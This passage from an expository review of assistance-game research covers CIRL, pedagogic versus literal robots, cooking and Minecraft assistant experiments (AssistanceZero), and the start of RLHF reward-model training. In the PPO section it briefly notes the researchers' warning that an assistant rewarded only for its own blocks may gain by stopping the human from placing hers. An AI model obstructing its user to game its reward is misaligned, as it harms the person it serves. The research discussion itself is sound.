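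They tested the method by computing the robot's beliefs in this one game, without human participants. As the modeled human became more rational, the PPBR robot's belief approached certainty, while the literal robot's leveled off at its ceiling. How rational she must be for the PPBR robot to become nearly certain depends heavily on its starting belief. If the literal robot has β = 1, the human has β = 5, and the side shape has an initial probability of 1/4, a block at the side raises the PPBR robot's probability for that shape to about 0.86, while the literal robot's can't get above 0.4.

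If the side shape has an initial probability of 0.01, the human needs a β of about 270 before the same block makes that shape more likely than not. The literal robot starts out so confident in the mixed shape that it usually builds the mixed shape wherever she puts her block. A human who wants the mixed shape gains only 0.017 by placing her block on top, so unless she is extremely precise, she will often place it at the side too. The claim that a user can correct the robot from any starting belief therefore depends on an idealized user.

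Many ordinary tasks fall outside the class. Each goal needs its own action, so there can't be more goals than human actions. A two-ingredient kitchen with three human actions and four recipes is therefore excluded. The office-supplies game is excluded because θ can take infinitely many values, and because making one of each item to teach the robot can reduce the human's reward. The block-building game breaks this requirement at the first move, since the first block is the same for either shape.

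The same difficulty is greater when a person is building a house or tidying a room, because almost any single action fits many possible results. Here the algorithm reports that the game isn't action-separable and returns no policy, so the robot needs a solver that can use evidence from several steps.

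## What the small test domains showed

Researchers have mostly studied assistance games in artificial tasks that are small enough to solve and easy to score. Some solved the games by planning. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) instead trained two neural networks together, with one standing in for the human. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) let the human give instructions in words. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it.

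| Study and domain | What the robot has to infer | Actions | Length | Method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: office supplies | Any θ from 0 to 1 | 3 each | One move each | Exhaustive calculation | None |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: grid navigation | 3 or 10 numerical weights | 5 each | One demonstration, then the robot alone | Approximate best response to IRL | None |
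| Fisac and colleagues: ChefWorld | 2 or 4 recipes | Chop, slice or wait; the robot can also purée and toast | Several turns | Value iteration | None |
| Malik and colleagues: cooking game | 2 to 6 recipes | 3 to 8 each | 2 steps in the trial with people | Exact and approximate POMDP solvers | 12 |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac: block building | 2 shapes | 2 each | One move each | One round of best responses | None |
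| Milli and Dragan: colored tiles | 8 reward functions | Moves on a grid | One demonstration | Bayesian inference | 60 |
| Woodward and colleagues: collecting objects | 2 kinds of object | 5 each | 10 steps | Joint training of two networks | 10 |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues: gems and household tasks | 4 gems, or 6 to 12 tasks | Moves, and handling of objects | Many steps | Planning with a fixed human model | 100, as observers only |

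Several of these studies compare CIRL pairs with IRL pairs. In a CIRL pair, the human teaches through her actions and the robot interprets them as teaching. In an IRL pair, the human acts as if she were alone and the robot interprets her actions on that assumption.

### What teaching is worth

In the office-supplies game, the human's best move is to make one paperclip and one staple when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The robot's replies are also optimal. After seeing one of each, it can infer that θ lies between these thresholds, with an expected value of 0.5, so making 50 of each is worth 50, while making 90 of one kind is worth only 45 on average. After seeing two staples, it can infer that θ is below 41/92, with an expected value of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is worth about 70 on average.

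However, the average gain from teaching is tiny. If all values of θ are equally likely, θ has only an 11% chance of falling between the thresholds, and the gain there is at most 5. Averaged over all values, teaching adds 25/92, or about 0.27, to an expected total of 69.

The 2016 grid navigation test used rewards with more dimensions. The human steers a robot from the middle of a map for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random position and acts alone. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, an expert heads straight for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A human who is trying to teach the robot visits both areas of high reward, and the robot then infers the rewards across the map much more accurately.

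Teaching led to lower regret and more accurate inferred rewards than expert demonstrations did, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The gain in accuracy was larger with three features than with ten, perhaps because three are easier to teach. With 500 simulated cases, a low p-value shows that the advantage is consistent, but not necessarily large.

### Waiting as a signal

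Malik and colleagues found that, in a kitchen with three ingredients, the optimal CIRL pair always prepared the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. When the only recipes are a sandwich and a soup, both robots start by preparing meat. An IRL human who wants soup may start with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may start with bread or meat. If she starts with bread or meat, the robot doesn't know which dish she wants.

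In the CIRL solution, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues call this wait pure signaling, because it would only delay a human cooking alone. It doesn't delay the pair, since a sandwich takes three units and two players need two steps to prepare them whether or not she waits.

Fisac and colleagues found a similar signal in ChefWorld, where the ingredients are spinach, tomatoes and bread. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Only the salad contains chopped spinach. When she waits on the second turn, a pragmatic robot reasons that she would have chopped spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. An IRL robot sees the same actions but makes the wrong dish.

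With four equally likely recipes, the two pairs succeeded at these rates:

| Human | IRL pair | CIRL pair |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the human's actions are so noisy that neither pair does much better than a robot guessing among four recipes. At β = 5 the CIRL pair succeeds about twice as often as the IRL pair. But both the human and the robot differ between the pairs, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the improvement.

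### Mismatched partners

Malik and colleagues separated the two by pairing each type of human with robots trained for other types. They used three ingredients and four recipes, and recorded how often each pair prepared the right dish:

| Human's actual behavior | Robot expects rational CIRL human | Robot expects Boltzmann CIRL human | Robot expects rational IRL human | Robot expects Boltzmann IRL human | Average |
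|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| CIRL, Boltzmann | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| IRL, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| IRL, Boltzmann | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The human's behavior affects success far more than the robot's training does. The average success rate is 0.91 to 0.94 with a pedagogic human and 0.41 to 0.70 with a non-pedagogic one. When the human is pedagogic, a robot that expects a rational IRL human does as well as the robots trained for CIRL. Some signals, such as preparing tomatoes when only one dish contains them, need no special interpretation.

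In ChefWorld, by contrast, the outcome depended on how the robot interpreted the human's waiting. A pragmatic robot therefore has an advantage only when a robot that assumed the human was acting alone would misinterpret her signal or fail to interpret it.

Malik and colleagues repeated the test with more kinds of human error. Some simulated humans received a bonus of 0.25 whenever they waited, which should make waiting a less reliable signal. Pedagogic humans still did much better than the others.

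### Whether to assume that the human is teaching

A robot's designer usually can't know whether users will try to teach the robot. Milli and Dragan illustrate the risk of guessing wrong with a robot that watches someone walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a literal human, who acts as if alone, is equally likely to choose either. A pedagogic human always chooses the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is.

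Suppose the robot thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot raises its probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain of it. If she was literal, the pragmatic robot is too confident.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared reward, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

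1. Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot.
2. Pedagogic human and literal robot.
3. Literal human and literal robot.
4. Literal human and pragmatic robot.

The proof compares each pair with the next. The first pair is at least as good as the second because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second is at least as good as the third because a pedagogic human, by definition, does no worse with a literal robot than a literal human does. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

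The last step also lets us check the cooking results. The robot trained for a rational IRL human should do at least as well with her as any other robot. But it succeeded 70% of the time, while a CIRL robot succeeded 74% of the time. The difference is probably due to chance or an inexact solution, so gaps of a few percentage points in that table mean little.

Milli and Dragan conclude that building literal robots may be safer, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. It compares the two mismatched pairs, which differ in both the human and the robot, while a designer can choose only the robot. The right choice also depends on how common teaching is and how serious each mistake is.

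The block-building game makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose the robot gives the side shape a probability of 1/4 and neither player makes random errors. The pair then builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 75% | 62.5% |
| Pedagogic human | 75% | 100% |

The literal robot builds the mixed shape whatever the human does, so it is right 75% of the time. The pragmatic robot does 25 percentage points better if the human teaches. If she doesn't, it does 12.5 points worse, because a literal human who wants the mixed shape places her block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice if more than a third of users teach, even though the theorem's ranking still holds exactly.

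Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this criticism that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to a user's actions whether or not its model of her is accurate, which gives her more control over the result. This is true in the block-building game, where nobody can get the literal robot to build the side shape. But this control helps only users who know, or can find out, how the robot will interpret them. When other users take an action they didn't mean as a signal, the robot's stronger response makes its mistake bigger.

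### What people did

Milli and Dragan tested their argument on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. Each person walked across a grid to a goal worth ten points. The grid had tiles in three colors, and each color was either safe or took away two points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own walk. The others learned that another person would see their path and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points too. This second group, who had a reason to teach, often visited several safe colors or looped over safe tiles.

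When simulated humans followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot inferred their rewards more accurately than the literal robot did. With real people, the pragmatic robot did worse than the literal one whether or not they were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant for those who were. Of the two mismatched pairs, a literal robot with people who were teaching did significantly better than a pragmatic robot with people who weren't, as the theorem predicts.

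One reason may be that people taught inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

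A more realistic human model, which mixed literal and pedagogic behavior, predicted the participants' actions much better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic one, but a robot using it inferred their rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict actions better than another and still infer goals worse.

The proof uses nine demonstrations, three from people with goal A and six from people with goal B. One of the A demonstrations and two of the B demonstrations look alike. A model that matches the true frequencies assigns this ambiguous demonstration a probability of one third under each goal, so a robot that considers both goals equally likely learns nothing from it. A second model wrongly puts the probability under B at two thirds. The robot then favors B, which is correct for two of the three ambiguous demonstrations. The second model's error happens to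 offset the robot's mistaken assumption that the goals are equally common.

These participants taught by giving one demonstration to another person. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. Each game had three ingredients and two steps, and the robot moved first. Each person played four games with each robot, one each with two, three, four and five recipes.

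The CIRL robot did better overall, but only marginally (p = 0.08). The difference was clear with five recipes and absent with two, three or four. Each person played only one five-recipe game with each robot, so the clearest result is based on 24 games.

Participants rated the CIRL robot higher on every scale, including trust and capability, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. But they knew which robot was which, and the experimenters had described the CIRL robot as a "student" that expected to be taught and the IRL robot as an "observer" that would only watch. This may have influenced the ratings and how people played, although many said they behaved similarly with both robots.

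Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" when they introduce it, but claim "strong evidence" for CIRL when they discuss the results. The first description is more accurate. At most, the pilot suggests that people with technical training can teach through their actions when told that the robot expects it.

### Assistants that learn the signals

Planners need a formula for human behavior. Woodward and colleagues instead had an assistant learn what a partner's actions mean by training it alongside a second network, the "principal", which was given the goal. The two moved around a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects of two kinds. They earned a point for each object of the right kind and lost one for each of the wrong kind. The assistant could not observe rewards during a game, so it had to infer the goal from the principal's actions.

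| Average reward per game | Moving is free for the principal | Each move by the principal costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal with trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal with assistant that is told the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a large penalty, the principal moved just enough to indicate the goal, or indicated it by staying still. The assistant then did nearly all the collecting.

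In another version, each player could see only the neighboring cells, and the assistant already knew the goal in half of the games. The pair developed a form of question and answer. An assistant that didn't know whether to collect an object moved into the principal's view. The principal approached until it could see the object, then took one more step only if the assistant should collect it. This exchange emerged without being programmed because it increased the shared reward.

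Ten people then took the principal's place in a version with images of lemons and plums. They averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement. The trained principal averaged 4.6 with the same assistants.

Woodward and colleagues attribute this gap to the 12% of games in which the assistant went for the wrong fruit. Without those games, people scored 4.7, about the same as the trained principal. The comparison somewhat favors the assistants, because it excludes their failures with people but not those with the trained principal. Still, it suggests the assistants had more trouble inferring what people wanted than working with them.

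Networks that train together can also develop conventions that only they share. In one experiment, the two networks always made the same first move, but its direction differed between training runs. These conventions are arbitrary codes like those in the slot-machine example, but produced by learning. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners, which would make such codes less useful.

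### Instructions in words

The cooking game is interesting because the human can't name the dish, but people who want help usually ask for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow such requests in their method, CLIPS. They assume the human plans for both players, follows her own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the planned actions aloud. For each possible goal, the assistant works out the plans that would achieve it and uses a language model to estimate how likely the human's sentence would be under each plan. It then updates its belief about her goal using both her words and her actions.

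In one household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". CLIPS infers that she needs three of each. In a grid puzzle with colored gems behind locked doors, the human asks for a red key. There are three, and CLIPS picks the one on the way to the gem she seems to want.

The update leaves out the assistant's own past actions. The human's plan covers both players, so an assistant that counted its own actions as evidence could conclude from its inaction so far that the human's goal needed no help.

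After the human had acted and spoken, CLIPS and the simpler versions gave the true goal these average probabilities:

| Evidence used | Gem puzzles (30 problems) | Household tasks (25 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the gem puzzles, the plans from the other methods tested were 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. GPT-4V, a multimodal model from 2023, did worse than CLIPS at both inferring the goal and choosing how to help, but it is too old to indicate how current models would do.

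The 100 participants in this study watched the gem puzzles and judged what the human wanted and how the robot should help. Their average judgments agreed closely with those of CLIPS (correlations of 0.93 and 0.96). None of them worked with the assistant, which helped a simulated user that followed a joint plan to the true goal, much as CLIPS assumes. The study therefore shows that CLIPS interprets requests much as onlookers do, but not how well it would work with a real user.

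CLIPS also can't plan to ask a question. It chooses each action assuming that the goal will be revealed immediately afterwards, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning over future beliefs to fix this, but that would bring back much of the computation CLIPS avoids.

### What real tasks add

Laidlaw and colleagues describe earlier assistance games as small two-dimensional grids with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. They also call the goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, unrealistic. Their own Minecraft environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The 2016 grid navigation test is a partial exception because it used up to ten continuous weights, but its human and robot never worked at the same time.

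The test domains differ from real requests for help in more than size. In all these domains, the human knows exactly what she wants and never changes her mind, and a simple rule determines whether she got it. But someone who asks for help with an essay may discover what she wants only after seeing a draft. Most of the games also end within a few moves, so a single clear signal is unusually valuable and a misunderstood human has little chance to correct the robot.

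The robot also starts with a complete list of possible goals. CLIPS checks every goal on its list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes impossible as the number of goals, plans and commands grows. They suggest sampling the likely ones instead. That would save computation, but it wouldn't help with a goal the designer never thought of. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the goals on the list, so a robot that knows only sandwiches and soup will keep choosing between them for a human who is making a salad.

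## Planning against a fixed human model: AssistanceZero

The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for a robot to check one by one as it could with six recipes. Two simplifications let them train an assistant for it. They fixed the human's policy in advance, so they had to find only the assistant's, and they trained a neural network to predict the goal instead of computing an exact belief. They call the resulting algorithm AssistanceZero.

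### The assistance POMDP

If the human's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) is fixed, the robot is the only decision-maker. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best response to such a policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which they call an assistance POMDP. Its hidden state is (s, θ), as in the coordinator's problem, but its actions are only the robot's. The human's choices become part of the environment's randomness.

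With Malik and colleagues' update, the solver also chooses only among the robot's actions, but it has to calculate the probabilities of the human's actions during planning. With a fixed human model, a designer can write those probabilities down beforehand or learn them from recordings of people. Any POMDP method then applies, including trial and error in simulation.

With the human model fixed, the planner no longer searches for the best pair of human and robot policies. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that in an optimal pair, each policy is a best response to the other. But a best response to an arbitrary human policy can belong to a much worse pair, like the literal human and literal robot in the block-building game.

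Fixing the human model also means that the solution is optimal only for the modeled human, and nothing in the POMDP limits the loss if a real user behaves differently. The problem is still hard in the worst case, since Fern and Tadepalli's hardness result already assumed a fixed human policy.

### A house that only the human can see

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human and an assistant build a house together. Only the human sees the finished design. They can't talk, but each sees what the other builds. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every step a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing.

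The reward is the reduction in edit distance, which is the number of blocks the players still have to place or break to finish the house. A correct action earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.)

Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions, but that figure appears to include about 11,000 ways of giving a block to the other player, which the version they tested doesn't use. Moving, breaking any block and placing any type of block anywhere come to about 12,000 actions. Most of these are invalid at any given moment because players can reach only nearby locations.

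The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ counts possible arrangements of blocks, but the goals come from a collection of houses that people had built when asked to build any house they liked. Houses have walls, floors and roofs in predictable places, so an assistant can infer a lot from a few blocks. It needs to know very little about the design to help dig out a foundation, but a great deal to add the final decorations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant only on houses it had not seen in training.

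### Why standard reinforcement learning did almost nothing

They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that runs a policy many times and makes actions more likely when better-than-expected rewards follow them. They gave the policy network a memory, which could in principle track the evidence about the goal without an explicit belief. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes this approach as novel in 2017 and standard now.

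In Minecraft, the resulting assistant didn't help at all. An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random, and nearly all of them are wrong, so the clearest early lesson is that it can avoid losing points by not building. To gain from placing a block, the assistant must be more than 50% sure that the block is correct, but it has little reason to learn about the goal while it isn't building. The reward also includes the results of the human's actions, which the assistant barely controls, so its own contribution is hard to detect.

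Laidlaw and colleagues tested 21 variants. The best built 7% of the house. It had no memory, received an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, and counted only the reward from the assistant's own actions. The researchers warn that counting only this reward abandons the assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks may gain by stopping the human from placing hers.

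When the best PPO variant was also trained to predict the goal, its share of the house fell from 7% to 3%. Predicting the goal helps only if the assistant can use the prediction to choose better actions, which AssistanceZero does by search.

### Four predictions and a tree search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because the rules tell it what each move leads to. An assistant knows the rules for blocks, but not what the human will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes two further predictions from the history of the game:

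| Output | What it predicts | Role in the search | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Promising assistant actions | Decides which actions to explore | The actions that the search preferred |
| Value | Total future reward | Replaces playing the game to the end | The rewards that actually followed |
| Goal | The block type at each location in the finished house | Estimates the reward of each action | The true house |
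| Human action | What the human will do next | Simulates her replies | What she actually did |

The training loss has one term for each output and a fifth for stability. At each step it is

λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p(aᴴ | h)

Here h is the history, G is the discounted reward that followed, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The two logarithmic terms penalize the network for giving a low probability to the true house or to the human's real action. The fourth term keeps the goal prediction close to the one the network made when it first collected the data. Without this term, the network adapted too much to the houses it had seen most recently, and the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18%, although each figure is uncertain by about five points.

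The search resembles POMCP, but uses the network's predictions in place of POMCP's known model and random play. It gives rarely tried actions a bonus, which is larger for actions that the policy output favors. Each simulation samples the human's actions from the human-action prediction and estimates rewards by averaging over the goal prediction. When a simulation reaches a new history, it stops and uses the network's value estimate for the rest of the game.

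The assistant favors the actions it visited most often in these simulations. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at a location in the foundation, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The search scores the human's blocks using the prediction made after she places them, because her choice is evidence about the design.

This is also how the method handles 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. An exact belief would need a probability for each goal, while the network outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers. These numbers can't represent that the door is on the left or the right but not both. That doesn't matter for scoring the next block, because the reward is a sum over locations, so the expected reward depends only on the probabilities at each one. Once the human has placed a door on the left, the network makes a new prediction from the longer history.

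The search also has to simplify the choice of action, because 100 simulations per step in training are too few to try thousands of blocks and locations. It first chooses a type of action, such as placing a block, and then chooses the details.

### Results with a simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained and tested each assistant with the same simulated human, a network that imitated recorded players. In the table, the human's actions include only placing and breaking blocks.

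| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero saved the human about a fifth of her actions, and the pair still completed more of the house. The last row shows that it doesn't need to search while it helps, because the policy output has already learned what the search would recommend. However, an AssistanceZero network without memory contributed nothing measurable.

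The comparison doesn't give the two methods equal training compute. Based on the reported settings, AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps, with 100 simulations at each, while PPO trained for about 4.9 million steps without search. PPO failed so completely that more training alone seems unlikely to fix it, but the experiment doesn't rule that out.

### Earlier evidence from Overcooked

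An assistant that responds perfectly to its human model can still fail with people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. Both know the goal, so the game tests coordination without a hidden reward.

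Many game-playing programs learn by playing against copies of themselves. An opponent who plays worse than those copies makes a competitive game easier to win, but in a cooperative game, a partner who plays worse can ruin a plan that relied on both players. Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of other agents, to an agent trained with a network that imitated people. For each of five kitchen layouts, they had about 16 recordings of human pairs, and they used half to train the imitation network and half to build a separate simulated human for testing.

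The agents trained without human play did very well with agents like themselves and far worse with the simulated human. In one ring-shaped kitchen, they would only go around in one direction and kept colliding with a partner until the partner gave way. The agent trained with imitations of humans could lead or follow. With 60 real users, it scored significantly higher overall than both alternatives, though in two kitchens it only roughly matched the better of them.

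The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the stubborn agents, which the imitated human couldn't do. A fixed human model leaves out this kind of learning. It can also mislead a planner badly. When Carroll and colleagues had an agent plan using one imitated human as its model and tested it with the other, the agent got stuck in loops. They had made both human models deterministic to keep the computation feasible, which may have made the planner more brittle.

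Later work in *Overcooked* tried to prepare agents for more kinds of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained on a pool of skilled partners, who had different habits but the same tastes, ignored the tomatoes and spoiled the soup by mixing in onions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, and only the agent trained on a diverse set of conventions scored higher with them than an expert human partner did. The second result suggests that training with a broad range of partners can partly make up for the lack of an accurate human model.

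### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for their game. For the two reward-based models, they trained networks, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, to build a known house as well as possible. The PPO version included some randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality.

The other six models used recordings of five people building houses over 18 episodes. In half the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the design. Three of the models imitated these people, using the solo episodes, the assisted ones or both. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high reward but starts from the imitation model's predictions of what a person would do.

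The table shows the two reward-based models and, for the other models, the versions that used all the recordings. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real people's actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House built in 10 minutes | In 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
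| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.98 means that piKL typically gave a solo player's next action a probability of about 14%. AlphaZero typically gave it about 0.1%. Both reward-based models also built much faster than people do.

Imitation alone predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, because small errors led it into situations that the recordings didn't cover, where it made more errors. Adding the search corrected the speed but made the predictions slightly less accurate. One parameter controlled this balance, and Laidlaw and colleagues set it to match people's pace.

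They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-based models the worst. This matters for the theory in earlier sections, much of which assumes a rational or Boltzmann-rational human. But all the partners in these tests were models, so we can't conclude that piKL is best for real users.

The chosen piKL human model also has no reason to teach the assistant, although CIRL was meant to capture teaching. When the model plans ahead, it assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so its search never accounts for how the assistant will interpret a block. It may still imitate how people in the recordings reacted to a helper. An assistant trained with this model learns to treat ordinary building as evidence of the human's goal.

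A designer could avoid choosing a single model. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant keeps a belief about the person's biases as well as her reward, and plans with both. This handles a wider range of users but enlarges the hidden state, and the designer must still list the biases.

### Fine-tuned assistants and real users

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with a simplified version of how developers train language models. They generated 10,000 episodes with the imitation model and trained a network to predict its actions without seeing the house, much as a language model learns to predict text. They then fine-tuned this network to copy the expert helper from the recordings, choosing the best of 540 combinations of settings. All assistants worked with the piKL human:

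| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The test favored AssistanceZero in two ways. AssistanceZero had trained with the same piKL human used in the test, and the fine-tuned assistant had trained on only nine assisted episodes by one expert. More demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

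The study with real people removes the first advantage. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. They rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, and those for the fine-tuned assistant and AssistanceZero don't overlap.

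Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone, though the test was lenient (one-sided, p < 0.05). They were most impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one example, AssistanceZero built the walls too high, the human broke one block, and AssistanceZero removed the rest of the extra layer. This response follows from treating the human's actions as evidence about the goal, and nobody had to program it.

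### What made the game tractable

Laidlaw and colleagues show that a large assistance game can yield a useful assistant at a cost that a university laboratory can afford. They conclude that complex assistance games can be "tractably solved", but their results do not support this in the complexity-theory sense, because AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find even the best response to its human model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues class AssistanceZero among algorithms that work well in experiments, and say that provably optimal play had remained an open problem.

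That success relied on features of the game that made the problem easier. The goal predictor is trained on the true house, which the simulator provides in every training episode. The rules of the block world are simple and exact, and the simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. The reward is a count of correct and incorrect blocks. To train an assistant that helps with essays, a developer would have to supply a set of realistic goals, a simulated writer and a way to score the result, and an error in any of them would carry over to the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using language models for the last two.

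Other researchers have tried to avoid some of these requirements. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed an assistant that increases a person's ability to control her surroundings without inferring her goal. *MindZero* (2026) does infer goals, but its model generates the possibilities from scratch as it watches someone assemble colored blocks in a grid world. It faces the same trade-off as the Minecraft assistant, since late guesses are of little use and early ones can be hard to undo. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac return to the joint problem and solve for both players' policies, but in a far smaller game. None of these papers replicates the Minecraft results, which so far rest mainly on one environment and 16 users.

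The largest gap in the comparison is that Laidlaw and colleagues tested only the first stage of RLHF, fine-tuning on demonstrations. They explain that RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, and that when it is used for language models, people compare conversations that differ only in the last message. In Minecraft, people would have to compare two single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. They add that in language models, fine-tuning alone often performs almost as well as RLHF.

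Single actions are hard to judge, but judges could compare longer stretches of building, where the more helpful assistant would be easier to recognize. The observation about language models is weak evidence here, because their fine-tuning builds on vast amounts of text, while the Minecraft assistant had only nine episodes from one expert. The experiments therefore show that AssistanceZero has a clear advantage over imitating a few demonstrations, but they don't show how a reward learned from comparisons would have done.

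## How a reward model is trained from a batch of comparisons

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments left out the part of RLHF that learns a reward from human comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the whole procedure to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT. They first paid people to write good replies to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those replies. They then used comparisons to improve the fine-tuned model.

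### From judgments to a score

The developers have the current model generate several replies to a prompt. A labeler, someone hired to judge outputs, then picks the better of two replies or ranks a longer list. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers ranked between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a labeler can supply many comparisons after reading the prompt once.

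The reward model is itself a language model. The developers copy the starting model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and add one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete reply. They connect these scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The formula describes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 choosing between two options. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how likely one is to beat the other, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

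For a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

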